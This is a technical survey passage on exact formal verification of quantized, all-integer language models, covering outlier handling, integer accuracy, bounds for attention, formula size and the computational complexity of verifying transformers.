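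In 2024, Hu and colleagues identified large differences between channels (the entries of a vector) and between tokens as the main obstacle to all-integer language models. They found that outliers become more prominent as models grow, and that non-linear steps often have more variable outputs than weighted sums do. I-BERT's 8-bit scheme, designed for small models that analyze text, gave Llama models such a high perplexity that Hu and colleagues plotted it on a separate axis.

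Outliers also appear at the start of a prompt. The first token attends only to itself, so the activations at that position depend only on that token, and Solberg found tokens that produce far larger activations there than any in ordinary text. The program that converts a model to integers therefore runs every token in the vocabulary at the first position and adjusts the number formats until all the values fit. For Qwen3-32B, this removed two of the ten fractional bits from the vector that runs through the blocks, at every position. The check also proves that, with the final settings, no prompt can take either Qwen3 model out of its permitted ranges at the first position, because none of the 151,936 tokens does.

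### Shrinking the outliers

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues introduced LLM.int8() in 2022. It computes the channels that contain an outlier in 16-bit floating point and the rest with 8-bit integers, then adds the results. The 16-bit part complicates verification by bringing back floating-point rounding. The set of outlier channels also depends on the input, so the verifier's formula has to encode the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit computation for every channel. A designer could avoid both problems by fixing the set in advance and storing those channels as wider integers, but an outlier in any other channel would then be limited to 8 bits.

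SmoothQuant moves part of the difficulty from the activations to the weights. Like AWQ, it divides channel j of the activations by a constant s_j and multiplies the matching weights by s_j. Huang and Wen, who use a variant of it, give the usual choice of constant:

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α).

Here max|X_j| is the largest activation in the channel on some calibration text, max|W_j| is the largest matching weight, and α sets how much of the difficulty moves. (Their equation for the layer multiplies the activations by s_j instead of dividing, which would enlarge the outliers and is presumably a misprint.)

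Suppose α is 0.5, the largest weight in each channel is 1, and the largest activations are 3, 5 and 1,200. Each channel's constant is then the square root of its largest activation, and dividing by the constants turns the row (3, 5, 1200) into about (1.7, 2.2, 34.6). The finest power-of-two step that fits is 0.5, so the row is stored as the integers (3, 4, 69), which represent about 2.6, 4.5 and 1,195 in the original units. The small activations remain nonzero, but the third channel's largest weight is now 20 times the first channel's, which makes the weights harder to quantize.

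QuaRot and SpinQuant instead rotate the activations, which preserves a vector's length but spreads an outlier over all the vector's channels. QuaRot uses a random rotation, and SpinQuant learns one. Suppose one entry in a row of 5,120 is 1,200 and every other entry is 5 or −5. Without rotation, the scale is 16 and every entry except the outlier becomes 0. After a random rotation, the entries have a typical size of 17.5 and the largest is usually around 65. The row then fits without any division, and rounding moves each entry by at most 0.5.

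Smoothing and rotation can both change the weights in the verifier's formula without adding operations, which leaves the formula no harder than before. The smoothing constants are known in advance, so a conversion program can often multiply them into the weights. Solberg's program does the same with a random rotation. It first moves the normalization constants γ_i into the next weight matrix. RMSNorm then rescales each row according to its length, which the rotation preserves.

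However, the rotation doesn't reach every row. Inside the feed-forward layer, SwiGLU multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and a rotation applied before that step doesn't carry through it. Rotating the result would take another matrix multiplication while the model runs. Because its weights are constant, this multiplication would add no products of unknowns, but it would add many more sums and another rounding step.

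### A new scale for every row

Smoothing evens out the channels but leaves large differences between tokens. Hu and colleagues and Solberg therefore set many scales while the model runs. In Solberg's rule, the scale is 2^e, where e is the smallest allowed integer for which every entry a_i of the row satisfies

−127.5·2^e ≤ a_i < 127.5·2^e.

The function then divides each entry by 2^e and rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded up. The row (3, 5, 127) stays as it is. But 128 doesn't fit, so (3, 5, 128) gets a scale of 2 and becomes (2, 3, 64), which stands for 4, 6 and 128. Raising the last entry by 1 changes both of the others, so each stored integer depends on the whole row.

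For a known e, the verifier can encode the rounding with two inequalities per entry, as in a digit classifier. But e isn't known in advance, so the verifier needs a separate case for each possible scale. It must also require that at least one entry would not fit at the next smaller scale. Without that condition, the solver could store (3, 5, 100) as (0, 0, 6) with a scale of 16 and report a counterexample that the network can never produce. Solberg's cryptographic proof enforces the same condition by making the prover point to an entry that would not fit.

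In one step of the feed-forward layer, e can take 21 values, from 2 to 22. Each block of Qwen2.5-32B sets five such row scales at every position, so a 100-token prompt involves about 32,000 across the 64 blocks. In the worst case the possibilities multiply, so two rows, each with 21 possible scales, have 441 combinations.

Interval analysis can rule out many of these cases. If it shows that the largest absolute value lies between 1,020 and 2,039, the scale must be 16. An outlier can therefore help the verifier if it always appears in the same channel and varies little in size. Rotation would probably remove this advantage, because the largest entry could then be in any channel.

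Hu and colleagues use finer scales, which fit the row more closely but are harder to verify. Their 8-bit rule subtracts the row's smallest entry from each entry, multiplies the result by 255 and divides it by the difference between the largest and smallest entries. Each entry therefore needs a division by an unknown number instead of a shift.

The alternative is to fix the scale in advance and clip any value outside its range. Solberg does this for the queries, keys and values. Each stored integer is then independent of the largest entry in its row, as in a digit classifier, but the same scale has to work for every prompt.

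### How accurate the integer models are

The smallest reported loss for an all-integer language model of this kind comes from *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, published in September 2026. It converts Llama-3.1-8B in stages:

| Version, each adding to the one above | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit floating point | 7.5454 |
| 8-bit weights and activations, one scale per array | 7.6525 |
| SmoothQuant and a separate scale for every 128 channels | 7.5511 |
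| Integer softmax, normalization and SwiGLU | failed |
| 16-bit inputs to softmax and normalization | 7.5803 |

The final gap is 0.0349, or about 0.5%. Smoothing and finer scales removed almost all the damage from 8-bit activations, and most of the remaining gap appeared with the integer versions of the non-linear operations. Softmax and RMSNorm sum across a whole row, so their inputs need one scale per token, and 8 bits were too few with that scaling.

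Solberg's models lose more accuracy. The table compares them with the original models and with an ordinary 8-bit SmoothQuant version that still uses floating-point arithmetic between the matrix products. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Version | Perplexity | Same next token as original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
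| Qwen2.5-32B | original | 5.151 | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | SmoothQuant | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | all-integer | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | original | 7.444 | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | SmoothQuant | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| | all-integer | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | original | 8.455 | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | SmoothQuant | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
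| | all-integer | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The agreement figures look worse than the test scores, partly because many token changes are harmless. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B predicts the text's actual next token almost as often as the original does, 60.4% of the time compared with 62.0%.

Solberg looked for the causes of the perplexity gap by making one step at a time more precise. On Qwen2.5-32B, giving the queries and keys 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap. Computing softmax in floating point removed none of it, and neither did calibrating on text similar to the test text. The rest of the gap is unexplained, though the 8-bit activations that enter every weight matrix are an obvious candidate.

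Queries and keys have a problem similar to the outlier problem. Solberg uses one table of exponentials for the entire model, so all attention scores need the same scale, and the head with the largest range determines it. The first calibration of the Qwen3 models divided this scale badly between queries and keys, which left the keys in most layers with about 2 useful bits out of 8. Choosing the division separately for each group of heads removed 23% of the gap on Qwen3-32B and 53% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points. This changes only constants, so it doesn't make a verifier's formula harder.

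On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12-bit queries and keys would close the remaining gap. On Qwen3-32B, the largest loss comes from the row that SwiGLU produces, which the rotation doesn't affect. Leaving that row unrounded removed 57% of the gap, and rounding it to 9 bits instead of 8 removed 46%. Smoothing it with power-of-two constants made the gap several times larger.

Quantization can also change a model's behavior in ways that test scores don't measure. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."), compared with 92 for the original and 324 for the SmoothQuant version. A property about the form of an answer could therefore hold for one version and fail for another with a similar score.

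Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a response. FlashProve uses a third, much larger integer model, a version of the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to Solberg, this version picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

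### Whether the integer function is still an obstacle

These results suggest that exact verification is not held back by the lack of an integer function. A loss of about 1.5 points on MMLU matters, but the models remain useful, and the Llama result suggests that the loss can be much smaller. Part of Solberg's loss also comes from the cryptographic proof system, which works with numbers below about 2^31. With 12-bit queries and keys, the scores would be too large for its table of exponentials. Solberg estimates that accommodating them would make proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 30% to 68% longer. A bit-vector solver has no such limit, though wider numbers would slow it down too.

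The gaps in the function's domain also look manageable. Solberg ran the three models on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause failures, such as random bytes and one token repeated 4,096 times. No intermediate value left its permitted range. This doesn't prove that none can, and someone who knows the weights could search for a prompt that pushes a value out of range. But a designer can define the output for such cases, as Solberg did for rows with unusually small entries. Those rows had left the function undefined for seven possible first tokens of Qwen3-32B and two of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

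A more practical objection is that providers don't run these functions. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that ordinary floating-point inference diverges from an integer model on long sequences and when two tokens are nearly tied. A provider could serve the integer model instead, and Solberg measured how this affects speed for Qwen2.5-32B on one graphics processor. With a single request, the integer version generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for an 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests at once, the integer version generated text at 79% of the floating-point version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

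There is still a trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification. The integer models above depend on run-time scales or wider numbers, both of which enlarge a solver's search space. Fixed scales suit a solver best, but Solberg uses them for queries and keys, where precision is limited. However, both Solberg and the Llama study converted their models after ordinary training. Training with simulated rounding, which Zhang and colleagues used for QVIP's classifiers, might let a language model keep its accuracy with fixed scales.

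## Attention, model size and the limits of solvers

An all-integer language model can in principle be turned into an exact formula, but the formula is useful only if a solver can decide it. Attention makes the formula hard to decide even without rounding. Most transformer verifiers assume the network computes with real numbers, yet they still handle only small classifiers.

### Bounding a product of two unknowns

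A verifier can describe multiplication by a constant exactly with a linear function. For example, if an input lies between 2 and 4, three times that input lies between 6 and 12. But attention multiplies an entry x of a query by an entry y of a key, and both depend on the prompt. The surface z = xy is saddle-shaped, so a verifier that works with linear functions has to enclose it between planes.

Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a plane that never rises above the surface:

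xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The other three pairs of differences give one more lower plane and two upper planes:

- xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y
- xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y
- xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

According to Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Shi and colleagues used such planes in 2020 in the first method for verifying transformers. Shi's verifier encloses every product with these planes and traces the linear bounds back through the layers to the input, where the extremes of a linear function are easy to find.

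Let x lie between 2 and 4, and y between 3 and 7. The two planes that bound xy from below are 3x + 2y − 6 and 7x + 4y − 28. At the center of the box, where xy is 15, both give 13. The first plane is exact at the corner (2, 3) and 8 too low at (4, 7), and the reverse is true of the second.

The average gap between a plane and the surface over the box is the product of the two half-widths, here 1 × 2 = 2. If y is a constant weight, its half-width is 0 and the planes are exact, which is why classifiers don't have this problem. If both factors vary, doubling both ranges quadruples the average gap.

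These errors add up in an attention score, which in Qwen2.5-32B is a sum of 128 products divided by √128. If every entry of the query and key can move by 0.1 in either direction, the bound on the score is off by about 0.11 on average. If the entries can move by 1, the bound is off by about 11.3. Softmax turns a difference of 11.3 between two scores into a factor of about 80,000 between their weights.

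### Fitting the planes to the property

Verifying a property depends on how tight the bounds are at the worst input, and a plane with a small average gap can be loose there. Two groups arrived at the same remedy in 2026. Any blend of the two lower planes,

(1 − α)·(first plane) + α·(second plane), with α between 0 and 1,

is also a valid lower bound with the same average gap. A verifier can therefore choose α separately for each product to suit the property it is trying to prove.

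Huang and colleagues found the blends by noticing that the average gap depends linearly on the bound. Liu and colleagues started from the larger of the two planes, a and b, at each point, which is a tighter but nonlinear bound. They wrote it as a + ReLU(b − a) and replaced ReLU(t) with its standard linear lower bound, αt. Both groups then tuned α by gradient descent.

Both tested their methods on small transformers that classify text as positive or negative, using Yelp reviews and SST, a standard collection of labeled sentences. They let one word's vector vary within a radius and searched for the largest radius at which the verifier could still prove that the classification stays the same.

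Huang and colleagues used models with up to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. On the three-layer models, blending raised the average radius from 0.1300 to 0.1415 for Yelp and from 0.2706 to 0.2786 for SST. The new bounds gave a larger radius in about 85% of the comparisons, which is a weaker result than the introduction's claim that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. Depth affected the radius more than the choice of bound did. On Yelp, the best average radius fell from 0.3232 with one layer to 0.1415 with three.

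Liu and colleagues verified transformers with up to six layers, with eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers, as well as the four-layer TinyBERT. Their bounds were about as good as the older ones for one layer. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large, but the average search on SST took 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds.

They also offer a faster rule that picks one of the two planes outright by comparing how far b − a extends above and below zero. Their published formula always gives equal distances. In the example above, b − a is 4x + 2y − 22, which ranges from −8 to 8. The rule did change their results, so their program presumably computes tighter ranges than the formula gives.

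All these certificates cover far less variation than a free choice of prompt allows. In a model with two or more attention layers, changing one word makes every position vary from the second layer on. Huang and colleagues left out experiments with more than three varying words because the certified radius would have been too small for a useful comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words, so a certificate may not cover even one synonym.

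### Bounding softmax

The second half of attention multiplies each softmax weight by a value, and again both factors are unknown. But the weights are positive and add up to 1, and *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) uses this to get a much tighter bound. It starts from a range for each score and a lower limit for each value, and finds the lowest weighted average they allow.

Suppose the values at three positions are at least 10, 20 and 60, and the exponential of each score can be anything from 1 to 2. If all but one of the exponentials stay fixed, the average moves in only one direction as the remaining one grows. The lowest average therefore has every exponential at one end of its range. It is also best to raise the exponentials of the smallest values first, which leaves four candidates:

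- Raise none: (10 + 20 + 60)/3 = 30
- Raise the first: (20 + 20 + 60)/4 = 25
- Raise the first two: (20 + 40 + 60)/5 = 24
- Raise all three: (20 + 40 + 120)/6 = 30

The answer is 24. With 128 positions, the method compares 129 candidates instead of 2^128 combinations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can find a better bound from the score ranges and value limits alone.

They tested it on image classifiers with a single attention layer. For a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified images that they could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8% when each pixel's brightness could change by up to 3% of the full range. For a model that recognizes all ten digits, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%, even with changes limited to 2%. A complete transformer block, which adds a feed-forward part after the attention, was even harder to certify. On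 images of clothing, the certified share of all test images rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, though the model classified 70.8% correctly.

The bounds for the two-digit model also loosen quickly as the allowed pixel change grows. A proof requires a positive lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other label. When the allowed change grew from 2% to 5%, the average bound fell from 1.9 to −74.5 with the older method and from 4.6 to −2.1 with the new one. The remaining looseness comes largely from the ranges of the scores and values, which the new method takes as given. In a separate test on synthetic attention rows, the new method certified 18% of cases with 4 positions, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

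The argument needs only a lower and an upper bound on each exponential, so it should also work for the table entries of an integer softmax. The verifier would have to exclude the impossible case in which all the entries are zero and allow for rounding in the final division.

### Adding rounding to the bounds

Both the verifier and the model round their calculations. The standard way to handle the verifier's rounding is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe a version of their softmax bound that does this, but their reported results come from a faster program that uses ordinary floating point. For the clothing images at 2%, no certified margin was within 0.0001 of zero, so rounding probably didn't affect those results.

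A verifier can account for the model's rounding by treating each rounding step as an unknown error of limited size. For the example neuron, floor(s/4) lies between s/4 − 3/4 and s/4 for every integer s. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives bounds of this general kind for attention. They limit how far an attention head's computed output can be from the ideal output, and they remain valid when rounding errors enter as extra terms.

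Such bounds are sound, but they assume that all the rounding errors can push the result in the same direction. Consider a sum of 5,120 activations, each multiplied by 1 or −1 and each rounded to the nearest integer. A verifier has to allow for a total error of 2,560, although the errors typically add up to only about 21. The next attention layer then multiplies two of these widened ranges. Run-time scales can widen the bounds further, because a row with a scale of 16 can have errors of up to 8 in every entry.

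This approach is also incomplete, since a proof may fail only because the rounding allowance was too large. An exact verifier would encode every rounding step as an integer constraint, as the tools for quantized classifiers do.

No such verifier seems to exist for quantized attention, although suitable definitions of the arithmetic are available. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes an 8-bit chip design in which every operation, including rounding shifts, clipping and table look-ups, has exactly one correct result. Its designers rely on this to test the hardware on particular inputs, comparing its output byte for byte with that of a software model. Huang and colleagues list quantized transformers as a subject for future research.

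### The nearest exact encoding

*Are Transformers More Robust?*, by Liao and colleagues, comes closest to exact verification of a transformer. It keeps the products of two unknowns as quadratic constraints instead of enclosing them between planes, and it avoids exponentials by replacing softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

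p_i = max(a_i − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1.

For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the threshold τ is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. To find τ, the encoding sorts the scores, using 0/1 variables to represent their order, and then determines how many exceed τ. The solver looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the model give a wrong answer.

The lane-departure warning model receives 14 measurements at each of ten moments within one second and predicts whether the car is about to leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all. It has one layer with two attention heads of width 4, and the networks in the study have about 1,600 neurons. Liao and colleagues also left the division out of the normalization. When only the measurements from the last moment could vary, the problem had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500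 binary variables.

On five test inputs, the solver took 39 minutes on average. Tightening the ranges for sparsemax and searching outward from the original input cut the average to under 4 minutes. But some inputs in a later comparison took more than an hour.

The encoding is exact only for real-valued arithmetic, and it runs on Gurobi, a solver that tolerates tiny constraint violations. A quantized version would also need constraints for each rounding and clipping step, which would add many more integer variables.

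### What general-purpose verifiers handle

The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The networks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters and an image generator with up to 68 million, but some problems for the classifier change only a single pixel, and the generator has only five inputs that can vary.

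The transformer set is much smaller in scale. It contains two image classifiers, each with two or three layers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and an accuracy of about 60%. Each pixel may change by one brightness level, and a tool has 100 seconds per problem. Its designers replaced layer normalization with a simpler kind that uses constants fixed after training. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include the set in the main track.

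In the language problems, the tools verify only a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. It reads a vector that a separate, unverified model produces from each sentence. The closest thing to a quantized model is a set of traffic-sign classifiers without attention, which have up to 1.8 million parameters, most of them either 1 or −1.

The best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Halving the ranges of both factors in a product cuts the average error of its bounds to a quarter but creates four cases. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the search used by α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, on synthetic attention blocks with only four positions. In one setting, with ten minutes for each of 24 test instances, it proved 7, left 15 undecided and failed with an error on 2. Their own bound proved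 12, each in a fraction of a second.

Rounding also affected the competition's scoring. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice. The second time, they also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. Excluding one tool that relies on sampling, the number of results counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample rose from 7 to 58. Some of the added results may be correct proofs of properties that hold by a tiny margin.

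### The size of the formula for a 32-billion-parameter model

Even a 16-token prompt makes the formula for Qwen2.5-32B enormous. The model has 64 blocks with 40 attention heads each, and the queries, keys and values have 128 entries per head. Since each position attends to itself and the earlier ones, each head compares 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 pairs of positions. The table counts the products of two unknowns, using Solberg's versions of softmax and normalization.

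| Operation | Calculation | Products of two unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 64 × 40 × 136 × 128 | 45 million |
| Weighted values | 64 × 40 × 136 × 128 | 45 million |
| Division in softmax | 64 × 40 × 16 × 128 | 5 million |
| SwiGLU | 64 × 16 × 27,648 | 28 million |
| Normalization | 129 × 16 × 10,240 | 21 million |

The total is about 144 million, including 89 million for the scores and weighted values. The formula also contains about 500 billion multiplications by constants, because the blocks have about 31 billion weights and use each one at all 16 positions.

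The largest quantized classifier in the earlier comparison of exact verifiers has two hidden layers of 512 neurons. It has about 670,000 multiplications by constants and never multiplies two unknowns together. The language model has roughly 750,000 times as many multiplications by constants. The lane-departure transformer does multiply unknowns, but it has only about 700 quadratic constraints.

Even storing the formula would be difficult. At one byte per multiplication, it would take up 500 gigabytes before the solver started. An 8-bit multiplier needs about 200 logic gates, so the products of two unknowns would need 29 billion gates, and more because many of the factors are wider than 8 bits. The softmax tables add 348,160 look-ups, each with up to 1,025 possible results.

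Attention accounts for most of the products when prompts are long. Going from 16 to 4,096 tokens increases the number needed for the scores and weighted values about 62,000-fold, to about 5.5 trillion, while the number in SwiGLU grows only 256-fold.

Faster computers alone won't close this gap, because the products are also nested. The queries and keys of the second block depend on the output of the first, so their product multiplies values that were themselves computed from products, and the model has 64 blocks. Loose bounds in an early block widen the ranges in every later one, so the solver has more cases to search.

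### Checking one run and searching over all of them

Computers already check integer records of this size. For one run of Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens, Solberg's proof system commits to a record of about 600 billion values and 700 billion table look-ups, which is about as many entries as the 16-token formula has multiplications.

The record is far easier to check because it contains only known numbers. For the example neuron, it might list the inputs 2 and 2, the sum 3 and the output 0. A program then confirms that 3·2 − 2·2 + 1 is 3 and that 3/4 rounds down to 0. It can check each step separately without searching for unknown values, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the record. Even a product of two activations takes only one multiplication to check.

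A solver looking for a counterexample starts without any of these numbers. Given the prompt, it could calculate each value from the ones before it, and solving the formula would be little more than a slow way to run the model. Without the prompt, it has to find a record that violates the property or prove that none exists for any of the roughly 10^83 prompts of 16 tokens. A good solver rules out huge numbers of prompts at once, but this requires tight bounds on the values inside the model, and those bounds are weakest in attention.

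## What complexity theory does and does not rule out

Exact verification may be slow because today's algorithms are poor or because the problem itself is hard. Complexity theory addresses the second possibility, classifying problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. The verification problem is the yes-or-no question of whether any allowed input violates the property.

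- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.
- NEXPTIME is like NP, but the evidence may be exponentially long.
- An undecidable problem has no algorithm that always finishes with the right answer.

"Quickly" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory grows as a polynomial in the length of the description. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Each class in the list contains the one before it, and most researchers expect each to be strictly larger than the last.

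### The argument that rounding makes verification harder

Henzinger and colleagues argued that quantized networks are harder to verify in principle. Their argument has three premises:

- Verifying a real-valued ReLU network against linear inequalities is NP-complete.
- Deciding whether a bit-vector formula has a solution, with no network involved, is also NP-complete for the simple formulas they consider.
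- Verifying a quantized network against a property written as such a formula is PSPACE-hard.

They concluded that the extra difficulty comes from the quantized network, which would partly explain why tools for quantized networks lag behind the others.

The third premise is their own theorem. Its proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into verification problems. An example of such a formula is "for every a and b there is a c that is true exactly when a and b differ". Deciding whether statements of this kind are true is PSPACE-complete. Since a and b have four combinations of values, the proof represents each variable as a list of four bits:

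| Variable | Bits, one per combination |
|---|---|
| a | 0 1 0 1 |
| b | 0 0 1 1 |
| c | 0 1 1 0 |

The network builds the lists for a and b by shifting and adding, and it takes the list for c as input. The bit-vector formula checks all four positions at once. An input passes exactly when it gives a suitable c for every combination of a and b, so a passing input exists only if the statement is true. If the statement were "for every a there is a c such that for every b ...", c could not depend on b. The network would copy the first two bits of c into the last two, and no input would pass.

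With 100 "for every" variables, each list has 2^100 bits, far more than any computer could store, but the number 2^100 takes only 101 binary digits to write down. The proof depends on the problem's description staying short while the numbers in the network become extremely wide.

### The reply

Alsmann and colleagues proved in 2026 that the problem is only NP-complete if the network is already quantized, whether the property consists of linear inequalities or a bit-vector formula. It is in NP because a counterexample is short and quick to check. The problem description contains every weight at full width, so an input of the same width is short by comparison, and checking it only requires running the network on it and testing the property.

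Verification remains NP-hard at low precision because even a low-precision network can encode logical formulas. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1 and s = a + b + (1 − c), then ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is true and 0 otherwise. One more neuron can check that all such clauses are true. Deciding whether some input satisfies them all is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

The results depend on what the description includes:

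| Description of the network | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector formula |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Unquantized, plus a fixed-point format with its width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Unquantized, plus a floating-point format with its widths in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The PSPACE bound therefore holds only when the description combines an unquantized network, a bit-width written in binary and a bit-vector property. Verification with floating point is also PSPACE-complete if the size of the exponent is fixed. Otherwise, adding two numbers may require shifting one of them by an enormous number of bits, and the exact complexity class is unknown.

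Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer property language, not to quantization. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because in their results, verifying already quantized networks stays in NP with the same language. The NP results for unquantized networks with linear inequalities also seem less certain than the other results. The proof uses a theorem about exact linear programs to limit the size of a counterexample, with no explanation of how rounding affects that limit.

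Neither point makes the original argument apply to deployed models. A deployed model has widths such as 8 or 32 bits, and its file contains every weight at its stored width. Henzinger and colleagues noted that their property language is more expressive than common properties require. Rounding therefore does not put verification in a harder complexity class, although it can still make individual problems much slower to solve.

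### Transformers that accept texts of any length

A classifier has a fixed number of inputs, but the transformers that theorists study accept texts of any length, so a search for a counterexample might never end. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can decide if any text makes a given transformer output 1. Many verification tasks involve this problem. For example, if a transformer should output 1 only for texts in which a value follows every key, verifying it requires deciding whether any text that breaks this rule makes it output 1.

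Whether a transformer accepts at least one text is undecidable for transformers with exact arithmetic, and even for those whose number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proof uses tiling puzzles, which have rules for which tiles may be neighbors. A text lists the tiles row by row, and each row is one tile longer than the last. The transformer works out each tile's row and column from its position in the text, attends to its neighbors and checks the rules. It accepts exactly the texts that describe a correct tiling of any size, and no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether such a tiling exists.

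This proof needs attention that gives all its weight to the highest-scoring positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for ordinary softmax with two attention layers and no positional information. In the proof, each token's count is the value of an unknown in a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that two layers are enough for undecidability even if only the numbers inside attention get more bits as the text grows.

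### Why fixed width makes the problem decidable

A transformer with a fixed number of bits can't count indefinitely. An 8-bit counter that stops at 255, for example, can't distinguish 255 copies of a token from 300. Attention has a similar limit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer with constant precision can't attend uniformly to ever longer texts. If attention weights have 8 fractional bits, for instance, spreading attention evenly over more than 512 positions rounds every weight to zero.

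Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that if a fixed-width transformer accepts any text, it also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the transformer. Any long enough text contains passages that make no difference to the output, and the proof removes them. It assumes that the vectors marking positions repeat after a fixed period, and it removes only passages whose length is a multiple of that period, so the remaining tokens keep the same position vectors. A verifier could, in principle, try every text up to the maximum length. The length bound also puts the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text in NEXPTIME.

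With arbitrary position embeddings, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard but still decidable, because the position number eventually overflows or stops growing. Li and Cotterell (2025) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* that a fixed-precision softmax transformer without position embeddings is equivalent to a formula in a simple logic about the order of tokens.

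Yang and colleagues show that two fixed-precision transformers can agree on every text up to an exponential length and then differ. Tests on shorter texts would never reveal such a difference, so the exponential length is not just a weakness of the proof.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found that the shortest text a transformer accepts can be even longer with a different kind of attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other. A small transformer of this kind can require a text to list all 4-bit numbers in order, with a letter and a separator after each. The shortest text it accepts has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. With 20-bit numbers, the shortest text has about 23 million symbols, although the transformer is only moderately larger. Adding rules that link successive lists increases the minimum length to at least 2^(2^n) for a transformer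 of size polynomial in n. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

Fixed width has a similar effect in other architectures. State-space models read a text one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that for these models, too, it is enough to consider texts of at most exponential length, and that the problem is in PSPACE when the bit-width is constant. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) gives an upper bound of NEXPTIME for quantized networks that process graphs.

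### A model with a fixed context window

Deployed language models usually have a context window, a maximum number of tokens they can process at once. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so any property of a single output is decidable, but there are far too many prompts to try them all.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the complexity with a length limit depends on how the description states the limit:

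| Transformer and texts | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, any length | undecidable |
| Fixed width, any length, repeating position embeddings | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed width, any length, arbitrary position embeddings | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Length limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Length limit in unary (as n marks for a limit of n) | NP-complete |

A limit of a million tokens takes only 20 digits to write in binary, so a text can be exponentially longer than the written limit. If the limit is written in unary, the description is at least as long as the text. The unary result is the relevant one for a real model because the model's description includes billions of weights, so even a million-token prompt is short by comparison.

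Deciding whether an integer language model with a fixed window violates a property is therefore in NP, provided that a computer can check the property quickly, because confirming that a prompt causes a violation takes only one run of the model. The matching hardness proof uses a different kind of attention and exact arithmetic, so it doesn't directly cover integer softmax. But the feed-forward layers of an integer model can probably encode the same logic puzzles that a small classifier can, which would make the problem NP-hard too.

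### Hardness class or size

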